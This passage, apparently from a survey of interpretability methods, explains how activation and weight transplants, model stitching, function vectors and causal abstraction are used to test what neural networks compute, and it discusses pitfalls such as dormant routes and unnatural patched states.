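The comparison between 67% and 88% is not decisive either. Retrieval heads alone supplied about 71% of the full improvement in Gemma (50.5 of 71 percentage points, before rounding) and about 86% in Qwen 3-4B. Wessel identified these heads by their effect on which word the model outputs, so they are the most likely to carry a finished answer. The remaining improvement shows that the other heads contribute something, but they might only be strengthening the same word.

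Transplants from the donor with different words are much better evidence. The donor's answer doesn't occur in the recipient's prompt, so a transplant that simply relayed it would be marked wrong. Yet transplanting the induction heads raised accuracy from 17% to 54%, a gain more than two thirds as large as the same heads produced with matching words. It also raised accuracy on the ABB rule from 57% to 78%, which rules out a general push towards the first word. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on the ABA rule was 83% with both different and matching words.

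These heads must have carried information about the rule, which the recipient applied to its own words. Wessel ran this control only for the induction heads, so it is unknown how much of the 88% comes from the rule and how much from the donor's answer. Transplanting all three stages from a donor with different words would help separate the two.

### States that carry a task

Earlier work on function vectors showed that a state can transfer a task without carrying a particular answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with examples of a simple task, such as finding a word's opposite. They averaged each attention head's output over many such prompts and identified the heads whose average output most helped the model perform the task when the examples were scrambled. The function vector is the sum of these heads' averages. They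 added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, without replacing what was already there.

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six tasks, using prompts without examples and only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. With the vectors, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. A vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J continued with the opposite of x 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% of the time without it.

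The vector can't be relaying an answer, because it is an average over prompts with many different answers, yet the model uses it to produce the right answer for each new word. The vector works in early and middle layers, but its effect drops sharply in late ones, where too few layers remain to perform the task. The effect of a relayed answer changes with depth in the opposite way.

Wessel's experiments show which parts of the recipient a transplant still depends on. In prompts without examples, a function vector for the ABA rule raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the induction heads disabled, accuracy was still 65%, but with the retrieval heads disabled it was 13%. The vector replaced much of what the induction heads contribute, but the recipient still had to retrieve the word. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 to get this effect. At its original size it raised accuracy only to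 2%, so the experiment is better evidence of what the retrieval heads can respond to than of the signal they normally receive.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, re-examined function vectors with 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference between the average state with examples and the average state without them. The vectors usually still worked when the new prompt phrased the task differently. They worked best at layers 2–8, whereas the logit lens could read the answers only at layers 28–32. When Nadaf applied the lens directly to vectors that produced more than 90% correct answers, it still returned incoherent sets of words. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation, not answers.

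The conclusion is plausible, but the lens is weak evidence for it because the lens is least reliable in early layers. Nadaf also found that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the lens hardly ever ranked the correct answer among its top ten words at any layer. Some of this gap may come from differences in measurement. The lens was applied to runs without the vector and checked for one particular token, while the steering test usually accepted the answer anywhere in the next few tokens. A more flexible probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The stronger evidence for the conclusion is still that one vector can produce a different correct answer for each input.

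A task state doesn't always override the recipient's own instructions. The function vector that raised Qwen's success rate to 0.800 in Quirke's control left it at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. Variengien and Winsor's transplants did override an explicit question. One likely reason is that they replaced the whole vector at the last token, which removed the recipient's request from that position, while Quirke added the function vector and left the competing request in place.

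## Transplants between different networks

Most of the transplants so far took place within one network, where the later layers already use the same coordinates as the donor's state. Two networks trained separately usually represent the same information in different coordinates, so a state has to be translated before it can be moved from one to the other. Versions of a single language model mostly share their coordinates, so states can be moved between them directly.

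### Joining two networks with a fitted map

Model stitching joins the early layers of a donor network f to the late layers of a recipient network g:

stitched network = g_late ∘ T ∘ f_early

An input passes through the donor's early layers, T transforms the resulting state, and the recipient's late layers compute an output from it. The experimenter freezes both networks and fits only T, which is usually an affine map, T(s) = Ws + b. In a transformer, the same W and b apply at every token. Such a map can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates, but it can't replace several missing layers. If the stitched network performs about as well as the recipient alone, researchers often call the two internal states functionally similar.

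Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, and Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, describe three ways to fit T:

- **To the true labels:** T minimises the stitched network's classification error.
- **To the recipient's outputs:** T minimises the difference between the stitched network's output and the recipient's own output for the same input.
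- **To the recipient's activations:** T minimises the distance between the translated donor state, T(f_early(x)), and the recipient's own state, g_early(x).

Fitting to the labels can succeed even if the donor passes on nothing but the class. Suppose the networks tell cats from dogs, and the donor's state at the cut is a single number s, which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Pick one state c from which the recipient's late layers output "cat", and one state d from which they output "dog". Then use this map:

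T(s) = d + s(c − d)

It sends every cat to c and every dog to d, so the stitched network is exactly as accurate as the donor. The recipient receives only the picture's class and relays it.

Fitting T to activations is stricter but doesn't rule this out. With the same donor, the best-fitting T sends every cat to the average of the recipient's cat states. If the cut is late in the recipient, that average will probably still produce "cat". The recipient's real cat states differ from one another, though, so the error of the fit stays large, which is a warning sign.

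### Distant layers that fit together

In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, and separately Csiszárik and colleagues, stitched together networks that had learned the same task under different training conditions, and the stitched networks lost little accuracy. According to Balogh and Jelasity, this suggested that all successful networks arrive at functionally similar representations. The early studies mainly joined corresponding layers, such as the third block of one network to the third block of another with the same architecture.

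In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) also tried the other combinations. They trained 16 small ResNets, which are image networks built from repeated blocks, each to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For all 256 ordered pairs of architectures, they joined every block of the donor to every block of the recipient and fitted T to the labels.

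The stitches reached high accuracy whenever the donor's layer came later, relative to the length of its network, than the recipient's, even if the two layers were far apart. Joining an early donor layer to a much later recipient layer did not work as well. The researchers had expected each donor layer to fit only one or two recipient layers at a similar depth.

A relay would produce this pattern. The donor has already done most of the classification by a late layer, so T only has to supply a state that the recipient assigns to the same class. Much of the classification remains to be done at an early layer, and T is too simple to do it.

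Controls with untrained networks support the same conclusion. Accuracy was low for most combinations, so T couldn't classify the images by itself. But some stitches from a trained donor into the last layers of an untrained recipient worked. The recipient had learned nothing about the images, so the classification must have come from the donor.

Hernandez and colleagues also considered a different explanation, that late layers keep much more detail about the image than researchers usually assume. To test whether T was supplying artificial states, they measured how far its outputs were from the recipient's normal states. Label-fitted stitches typically produced outputs further from those states than activation-fitted ones did, but the difference was too small and inconsistent for them to draw a conclusion.

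Balogh and Jelasity used a simpler check. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer, and its closest match in a second network with the same architecture should be the corresponding layer. They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each method picked the right layer:

| Method | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
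|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to labels, judged by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Fit to activations, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Fit to activations, judged by error of fit | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

Under label fitting, a layer often scored as more similar to a different layer of the same network than to itself. Each label-fitted stitch had started from the activation-fitted one, which passed this test, so the further training had moved T away from a good translation. It usually moved T towards producing states that a detector could distinguish from the recipient's normal ones. Between two transformers, however, activation fitting was hardly better than chance when judged by accuracy.

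Balogh and Jelasity conclude that label fitting can still provide evidence against similarity. If T fails even when it can use anything the recipient responds to, the donor's state probably lacks something the recipient needs.

### Networks that use different cues

Smith and colleagues (2025), whose work Athanasiadis and colleagues summarise, raised a more direct objection. They trained networks to solve the same task using different visual cues, such as colour, and found that the networks still stitched together well. The stitch could also exploit a predictive cue that neither network had learned to use.

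Athanasiadis and colleagues change the images used for fitting. They start with random noise and adjust it until the donor's early layers represent it almost exactly as they represent a real training image. They fit T on these synthetic images and test the stitched network on real ones.

Suppose the donor recognises cats by a coloured pixel added to every cat picture. A synthetic image then needs only the pixel, not a cat. A recipient that detects cats will produce a different output for that image, and T will learn to translate the donor's "cat" state into that output. The stitched network will then fail on real pictures. Fitting to the labels can't reveal the problem, because both the label and the donor's state stay almost the same. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore use label fitting to check that the synthetic images are good enough.

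One experiment used four ResNet donors, each stitched into the same CIFAR-10 recipient. The first was the recipient itself, the second had a different random start, the third had learned its features without labels, and the fourth relied on coloured pixels. With ordinary images, every method of fitting the stitching transformation T gave high agreement with the recipient in the deep layers, even for the pixel-based donor. With synthetic images, agreement for that donor quickly fell to chance, provided T was fitted to the recipient's outputs or activations. Agreement fell more sharply the more a donor's training differed from the recipient's.

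Another test used a donor trained on different image classes and added coloured pixels that were new to both networks. Ordinary stitching learned to use the pixels with every fitting method. The synthetic images greatly reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing. In some transformers, fitting to the recipient's outputs still used the pixels more than fitting to its activations did.

In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity found that ordinary networks stitched together well with robust networks, which are trained on images with small distortions designed to cause errors. But the synthetic images also revealed differences between the two kinds of network, while pairs of robust networks remained more similar than any other pairing.

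These experiments show that ordinary stitching can miss differences in which image features two networks respond to. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of functional similarity to check their method against. They judge it mainly by whether it separates networks that ought to differ, and they tested only image classifiers.

### A perfect stitch between two algorithms

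Even networks that respond to the same features can use different algorithms. Suppose the two digit-adding networks from earlier keep whole sums until the end, then output only the last digit. Halfway through, network A holds (a + b, c) and network B holds (a, b + c). For the digits 2, 3 and 4, A's state is (5, 4) and B's is (2, 7). B's late layers add the two numbers they receive and output the last digit of the sum.

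If T is fitted to the labels or to B's outputs, it can leave A's state unchanged. B adds 5 and 4 and prints 9, the correct answer. Fitting to activations doesn't prevent this. A's state doesn't reveal a, but if the digits are random and independent, the best guess is half of a + b:

T(a + b, c) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2 + c)

This turns (5, 4) into (2.5, 6.5), and B again prints 9. The stitch gives the right answer for every set of digits, so the outputs don't show that the two networks hold different quantities. Testing inputs that A represents identically doesn't show this either, because digits with the same a + b and the same c have the same total. Only the error of the fit, the gap between (2.5, 6.5) and (2, 7), reveals the difference.

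Moving one number at a time does distinguish network A from network B. When the recipient's digits are 1, 5 and 1, inserting the donor's 5 as the first number makes A print 6, as before. In B, the first number is a, so replacing it with 5 gives 5 + 6 = 11, and B prints 1.

### Early and late layers of related language models

Fine-tuning starts from a base model's weights, so the base and fine-tuned models usually keep similar coordinates for their activations. In cross-model activation patching, both models process the same prompt, and the experimenter copies activations from one into the other. The donor and recipient differ in their weights rather than their inputs. In 2024, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues used this method to argue that fine-tuning on mathematics had strengthened an entity-tracking mechanism that the base model already had.

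Copying the states at every position is the same as stitching without T. Within one network, this would only return the donor's answer, but between networks the late layers differ, so the result can be informative.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used such swaps to find out whether the changes that fine-tuning makes to late layers work without its changes to early ones. Both versions continue the same prompt one token at a time until they first choose different tokens. Up to that point, they have processed identical text. Zhou then cuts both models about 60% of the way through and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. The score Y is the logit of the fine-tuned version's token minus the logit of the base model's token. Two differences measure what the new late layers contribute:

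effect on base states = Y(base early, new late) − Y(base early, base late)

effect on new states = Y(new early, new late) − Y(new early, base late)

Subtracting the first from the second shows how much the late change depends on the early one. Zhou calls this method first-divergence cross-patching.

| Fine-tuned model | Effect on base states | Effect on new states | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
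| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, work about as well on the base model's states as on OpenMath2's own. The late layers of the five instruction-tuned models lose about two thirds of their effect when run on the base model's states. An experimenter who tested the late layers only on their own model's states would find a large effect in both cases and could wrongly conclude that both sets of layers are self-contained.

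These models differ in many other ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two fine-tuned versions learned the same responses, in four formats such as JSON and reversed text. One received the format request in ordinary language, and the other as a meaningless code such as "DAX". Both used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. Yet the dependence on early layers was 5.56 logits higher with the codes in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 higher in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was higher in all six training runs.

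Zhou suggests that the base model already represents a familiar instruction, whereas interpreting a code requires new early computation. This is plausible, but the difference between the two versions is better supported than the absolute values. In two of the three Llama runs, the dependence was negative even with the codes, meaning that the late change worked better on base states. Zhou also had to replace the comparison token because the original one differed between the two versions. When the score used only the target token, the average dependence across runs was still higher with the codes.

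A positive dependence has at least two possible causes. The late layers may depend on a particular variable that the new early layers compute, or they may work badly on any state that differs from those that occurred in training. So Zhou claims only a local dependence and doesn't identify an algorithm. The effect also depends on the choice of tokens, and was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

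*Represented but misread* (November 2026) located a change more precisely by stitching at different depths and then patching different parts of the prompt. Six base models and their fine-tuned versions judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. For this task, the study located the change in two of them, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, whose answers had become less accurate with fine-tuning on example conversations. Stitching without T traced this change to weights in the early layers. From the middle layers onward, copying states at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question, transferred the change, but copying states at the text's own positions did not.

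The same study found an improvement on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". A probe could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the weights responsible for the improvement were in the middle layers. By mid-depth, the improvement again transferred through the positions after the statement. Those positions may already contain an answer by then, so the transfer doesn't show whether the recipient received that answer or a better way to assess the statement.

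### A head's output and its weights

Copying an activation transfers the result of the donor's earlier computation, whereas copying weights makes the recipient compute a result from its own states. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, copied both the activations and the weights of the same attention head.

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct name is Mary, but early in training the Pythia models assign a higher probability to John, the name that appears twice. By the end of training, one head attends to the second "John" and lowers John's logit. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head gives the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at the worst point in training and 93% at the end.

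To make what they call a graft, Dahiya and Blondin run the final model on a prompt, record the head's output and insert it into the early model on the same prompt. For the weight transplant, they copy the head's query, key, value and output weights, and its own bias terms, into the early model. The head then computes a new output from the early model's states. The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

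| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model's score | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Score with the head's final weights | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Share of the gap to the final model closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Correct choices with the final weights | 69% | 89% | 81% |

The graft raised the score by 0.583 in the 160M model and 0.752 in the 410M model. Grafting a control head with an output of similar size changed the score by +0.013 and −0.351. The finished output therefore helps the early model, but the graft doesn't show that the early model can produce it, because the final model had already computed which name to suppress.

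The weight transplant shows this, at least in part. The early model's states must already contain enough information for the new weights to find the repeated name. Copying the weights of eight other heads closed no more than 11% of the gap at any size, so copying weights from the final model doesn't automatically help. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left both tested models below chance, so the problem wasn't just that the head's output was too weak.

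Dahiya and Blondin don't treat the two effects as measurements of the same quantity. A useful further test would take the graft from a prompt in which Mary appears twice. If the graft carries a finished decision, it should lower Mary's logit even when John is the repeated name in the recipient's prompt. The transplanted weights should still lower John's logit.

Transplanting weights also closes only part of the gap. At 410M, adding the weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share closed from 68% to 88%. The suppressing head supplies one operation that the early model lacks, but the full behaviour also depends on other operations.

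### Finding where fine-tuning stored a change

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction to search a whole model. They give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt, then replace the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron in the base model with those from the tuned model. To measure success, they find a direction in the tuned model's activations that represents the instruction. They then calculate how much closer the base model's state moves to that direction, as a share of the gap between the two models.

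A comparison experiment copied activations from the tuned model into the base model. When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to write in capital letters, this method mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mainly identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the attention heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

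Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons help create the instruction signal and that the heads gather it and pass it on. To check this, they traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads back to earlier neurons. On average, the weight method also picked out 51% of the neurons they found for a head. Across six kinds of instruction, the average was 35%.

Sun and colleagues may have underestimated the importance of the heads, because they copied all the weights of each neuron but only the query and output weights of each head. They left out the key and value weights because several heads can share them. A head whose key or value weights had changed in an important way would therefore have scored too low. They also chose the six kinds of instruction because steering with the extracted direction worked on those instructions, so the results may not apply to instructions that a model represents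 less compactly.

Testing every neuron separately took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model. Sun and colleagues offer an estimate that takes seconds. It multiplies each weight's change by the sensitivity of the score to that weight. This method found about 80% of the 1,000 most important neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model, so in larger models a neuron's absence from the fast ranking is weak evidence that it is unimportant.

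### Swapping written reasoning

Researchers can also transplant written reasoning from one version of a model to another. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition problems. Dalton had each version write out its working, then gave that text to the other versions and asked them for the final answer.

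Accuracy depended mainly on which version had written the text. The final version's working led to better answers than that of the two earlier versions, and all three recipients did about equally well with it. A relay could easily explain this, because finished working for an addition problem usually contains most or all of the answer. The recipients could read the result from the text even if they couldn't have produced the working themselves.

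Dalton also tested whether the models use an internal carry by transplanting activations between different problems in the same model. In 47 + 38, the 7 and 8 produce a carry, so the answer is 85. If a model uses that carry, replacing it with 0 should change the answer to 75. Probes could read carries about equally well in the first and last of the three versions. But in 64 test pairs, copying the activations just before the relevant column never produced the complete predicted answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases in the first version and 12.5% in the last.

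The failures mean that similar probe accuracy is poor evidence that the two versions add in the same way. They don't prove that the models lack an internal carry, since the carry may be spread over more positions or layers than the patches covered.

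## Transplants that act through a route the network does not normally use

A late transplant can succeed because the donor has already computed the answer. A transplant can also succeed by activating part of the recipient that is inactive in ordinary runs. The output then matches the prediction, but the network reaches it by a route it never uses without the transplant.

This problem arises mainly when experimenters replace only part of an activation vector. They may suspect that a network stores a variable along one direction, as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. They then copy only that sum from the donor and leave the rest of the recipient's vector unchanged.

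### A network with three hidden numbers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that returns its input x. It computes three hidden numbers and then an output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3

The input normally affects the network's output only through h3, since the output does not depend on h1 and h2 is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call h2 dormant because changing it would still affect the output.

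Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 3. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) copies the donor's sum h1 + h2 into the recipient and leaves the recipient's h3 and difference h1 − h2 unchanged. The donor's sum is 3 and the recipient's difference is 1, so the recipient's h1 becomes 2 and its h2 becomes 1.

| Copied from the donor | Recipient's hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
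| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| the sum h1 + h2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Copying the sum produces the donor's output even though h3 still holds the recipient's 1, because the extra 2 comes through h2. Copying h1 and h2 in full has no effect, because only h1 differs between the two runs and it doesn't influence the output. Copying only their sum lets the difference in h1 change h2, which does influence the output.

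This problem remains even when the hybrid answer differs from both the recipient's and the donor's. Suppose a later step adds a second input, which is 10 for the recipient and 20 for the donor. The recipient's answer is 11, the donor's is 23 and the hybrid answer is 13. Copying h3 gives 13, but so does copying h1 + h2. The three-way transplant test would rule out a relay in both cases, but it couldn't show which hidden number normally carries x.

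### A direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using the same kind of Mary-and-John sentences as Dahiya and Blondin. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model finds "Mary", the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

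Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in that MLP. DAS learns a direction whose transplant has a chosen effect on the output, and it is trained to produce that effect by any route. The donor and recipient sentences differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch would make the model prefer "John".

The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. The experimenters then split the direction into the part that lies in those unused dimensions and the remainder, and patched each part separately. For comparison, they did the same with a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the share of the correct name's lead that each patch removed, with the share of answers that switched in brackets.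 Values above 100% mean that the repeated name took the lead on average.

| Patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| only its used part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| only its unused part | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| the whole vector | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP direction behaves much like h1 + h2. It loses most of its effect without its unused part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the correct name. The residual-stream direction keeps its effect in every version that includes its used part. This comparison is less exact because Makelov and colleagues counted as "used" only what the three main name-copying heads read, while the later layers together can read the whole residual stream.

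They also found an effective direction when they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, which had learned nothing about names. They argue that such directions will exist in almost any MLP between two parts of a network that exchange information through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead and checking how a direction achieves its effect.

### Does a cancelled contribution belong to the mechanism?

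In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how the network represents information, and think a good method ought to find them.

Their argument is easiest to see by rewriting the tiny network. Since 2·h2 equals the sum h1 + h2 minus the difference h1 − h2, the output is:

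output = sum − difference + h3

For every ordinary input, this is x − x + x. In this description, the sum carries x in every run and contributes to the output, so it isn't dormant, but the difference cancels its contribution. The patch raises the sum to 3 and leaves the difference at 1, which gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Mathematically, h1 and h2 are no more basic than their sum and difference.

Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network, where they call their own distinction artificial. They think GPT-2 is different because its attention heads and MLPs do recognisably different jobs. Rewriting GPT-2 in the same way would mean mixing activations from separate components. They also think it unlikely that so many MLPs contain strong contributions that cancel almost exactly, although they admit they have no definition of the "true" explanation.

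Wu and colleagues also object to the test that removes the unused part of a direction. They calculate that even h3, the undisputed route, keeps only 20% of its effect under this test. But they leave the remaining vector at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to unit length, it keeps the full effect, and so does what remains of (1, 1, 0), because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) keeps 40%, more than h3 does. The test therefore can't separate the genuine route from the disputed one in the tiny network, with or without rescaling. This result doesn't make the test useless in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

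The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar accuracies, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They regard 4% as a failure to find any structure, and point out that a patch can halve a tiny lead without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' own results give this some support. Every attention head in layer 8 scored 0% when they tested it alone, but the layer's whole attention output scored about 48%.

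Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had found directions in GPT2-XL that changed a fact, for example from "Paris" to "Rome", but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair. The experiment also tests only the trivial algorithm "return the donor's answer", so a component that merely relays that answer would pass.

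Researchers still disagree about whether contributions that always cancel are part of a mechanism. Either way, the patch is limited as evidence for an algorithm because it shows what the network does when something breaks the cancellation, and no ordinary input to the tiny network does that.

### States that no input produces

No input puts the tiny network in the state (2, 1, 1), because h2 is 0 on every input. But copying h3 gives (1, 0, 3), which no input produces either, because h1 and h3 are equal on every input. An unnatural state therefore doesn't by itself make a transplant misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when an unnatural state does make a transplant misleading.

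Grant and colleagues first show how easily partial transplants create states outside a network's natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Some combinations will always fall outside unless the coordinates can vary independently, as they do in a rectangle aligned with the axes. They also measured three common interventions in language models, including DAS, and found that all three produced states that differed from the natural ones by more than a natural baseline. They don't conclude that the earlier findings were wrong.

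The divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the claim is about. In (1, 0, 3), the mismatch between h1 and h3 has no effect because the output doesn't depend on h1. The same mismatch could still mislead someone making a claim about an intermediate step that uses h1.

A second small network shows how divergence can mislead. Its state is (a, b, c, d), and it computes three units:

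u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is 0 for all four.

A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the average A state and the average B state, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This changes the answer to A but activates only u3, which no natural state activates. The second B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and also gives A, but through u1, which one of the natural A states also activates. The same intervention can thus act through a normal route for one input and an abnormal route for another.

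The abnormal route can also change behaviour in situations that the experimenter didn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network by adding a third answer, C, and a number that represents context. The first patched state still gives A when the context is 0.5, but it gives C when the context is 0.9, even though every natural state would still give A or B.

### Keeping transplants close to natural states

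The remedy that Grant and colleagues test adds a penalty to the training of DAS:

total loss = error in the output + ε × distance from a natural state

The natural state is one in which the variables already have the values that the transplant should produce, or an average of several such states. The constant ε sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-number network, the target for an input of 3 is (3, 0, 3). The squared distance from this target is 6 for the patch through h2, 4 for copying h3 alone, and 0 for copying the sum h1 + h3. The penalty would steer training away from the dormant h2, but towards a direction that includes the unused h1.

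In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues then used artificial data with ten classes to test a version that trains on distance alone. This version reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The directions it found also worked better on classes spaced differently from those in training.

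Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids abnormal routes, and that they have no general method for recognising harmful divergence. Averaged targets can also produce the wrong output. In the four-number network, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are 0, so the network outputs B. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states diverge and testing each intervention in several contexts.

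### More than one sufficient route

Even a transplant that creates no unnatural states may not identify the route a network uses, because the network can have several. He and Wu's models with two connections between modules split their computation across both connections. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports more extensive redundancy in how pretrained models recall facts.

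The experimenters used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for a small set of layers that could process the name well enough for the model to answer "German". The chosen layers passed the state at Merkel's name from one to the next. At the skipped layers, the experimenters inserted states from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers didn't need to process Merkel's name.

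The first search stopped at the earliest layer after which the name needed no further processing, and a second search could continue to the end of the model. Each model received 2,000 prompts that it normally answers correctly.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer, first search | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer, second search | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Prompts for which the second search found a different set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
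| Prompts for which a mixture of the two sets also worked | 35.4% | 32.8% |

For most facts, at least two sets of layers were therefore sufficient. The mixtures took their early layers from the first set and their later layers from the second. The searches added one layer at a time and didn't try every combination, so there may be many more sufficient sets.

The last state in a set often wasn't enough by itself. LLaMA failed to produce the correct answer for 44.5% of prompts when the final state from the first search was inserted into all later layers, with Bill Gates states in all earlier ones. In those cases, the correct answer also depended on earlier states of the name, which other positions in the prompt can read before the final state is computed.

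In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that changing a layer's weights could alter a fact even when patching had not located the fact in that layer. Redundancy may help explain this. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can open a dormant route. Hochman and colleagues suggest that recall requires several steps, and that an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one, wherever the fact is stored. Both explanations could be right for different edits.

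Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the alternative layers in an ordinary run. Their method sends the output of one layer directly into a much later one, so it may activate routes that are normally inactive. The results also depend on which states are inserted at the skipped layers. When the researchers used earlier states of Merkel's name instead of states from the Bill Gates prompt, the average endpoint of LLaMA's alternative sets moved from layer 13.9 to layer 17.7. Disabling one set of layers wouldn't show which route the model normally uses, because another set may compensate, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect in 2023.

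## When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

The dispute over dormant routes is partly about what makes an explanation of a network true. Researchers who use patching mostly rely on the theory of causal abstraction to judge claims that a network implements an algorithm.

### The formal standard

Causal abstraction treats an algorithm as a graph of variables, in which each variable takes its value from the variables that feed into it. In the program that adds a and b first, a and b feed into the variable a + b, and then a + b and c feed into the total. A researcher can change one variable in the graph and calculate what the rest of the algorithm would do.

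An alignment map connects the graph to the network. It assigns each variable its own part of the network's activations, with a rule for translating those activations into the variable's value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same result in both:

translation of (network after a transplant) = algorithm after the matching change

The equation has to hold for every input and every transplant that the map covers. Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so experimenters report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of transplants after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In principle this share covers every pair of donor and recipient inputs, but experimenters usually test a random sample.

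Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with a tiny network that answers True only if both of its inputs are True. It codes True as 1 and False as 0, and has two hidden units:

H1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

H2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network answers True if H1 + H2 − 1 is above 0, and it is right on all four inputs:

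| Inputs | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
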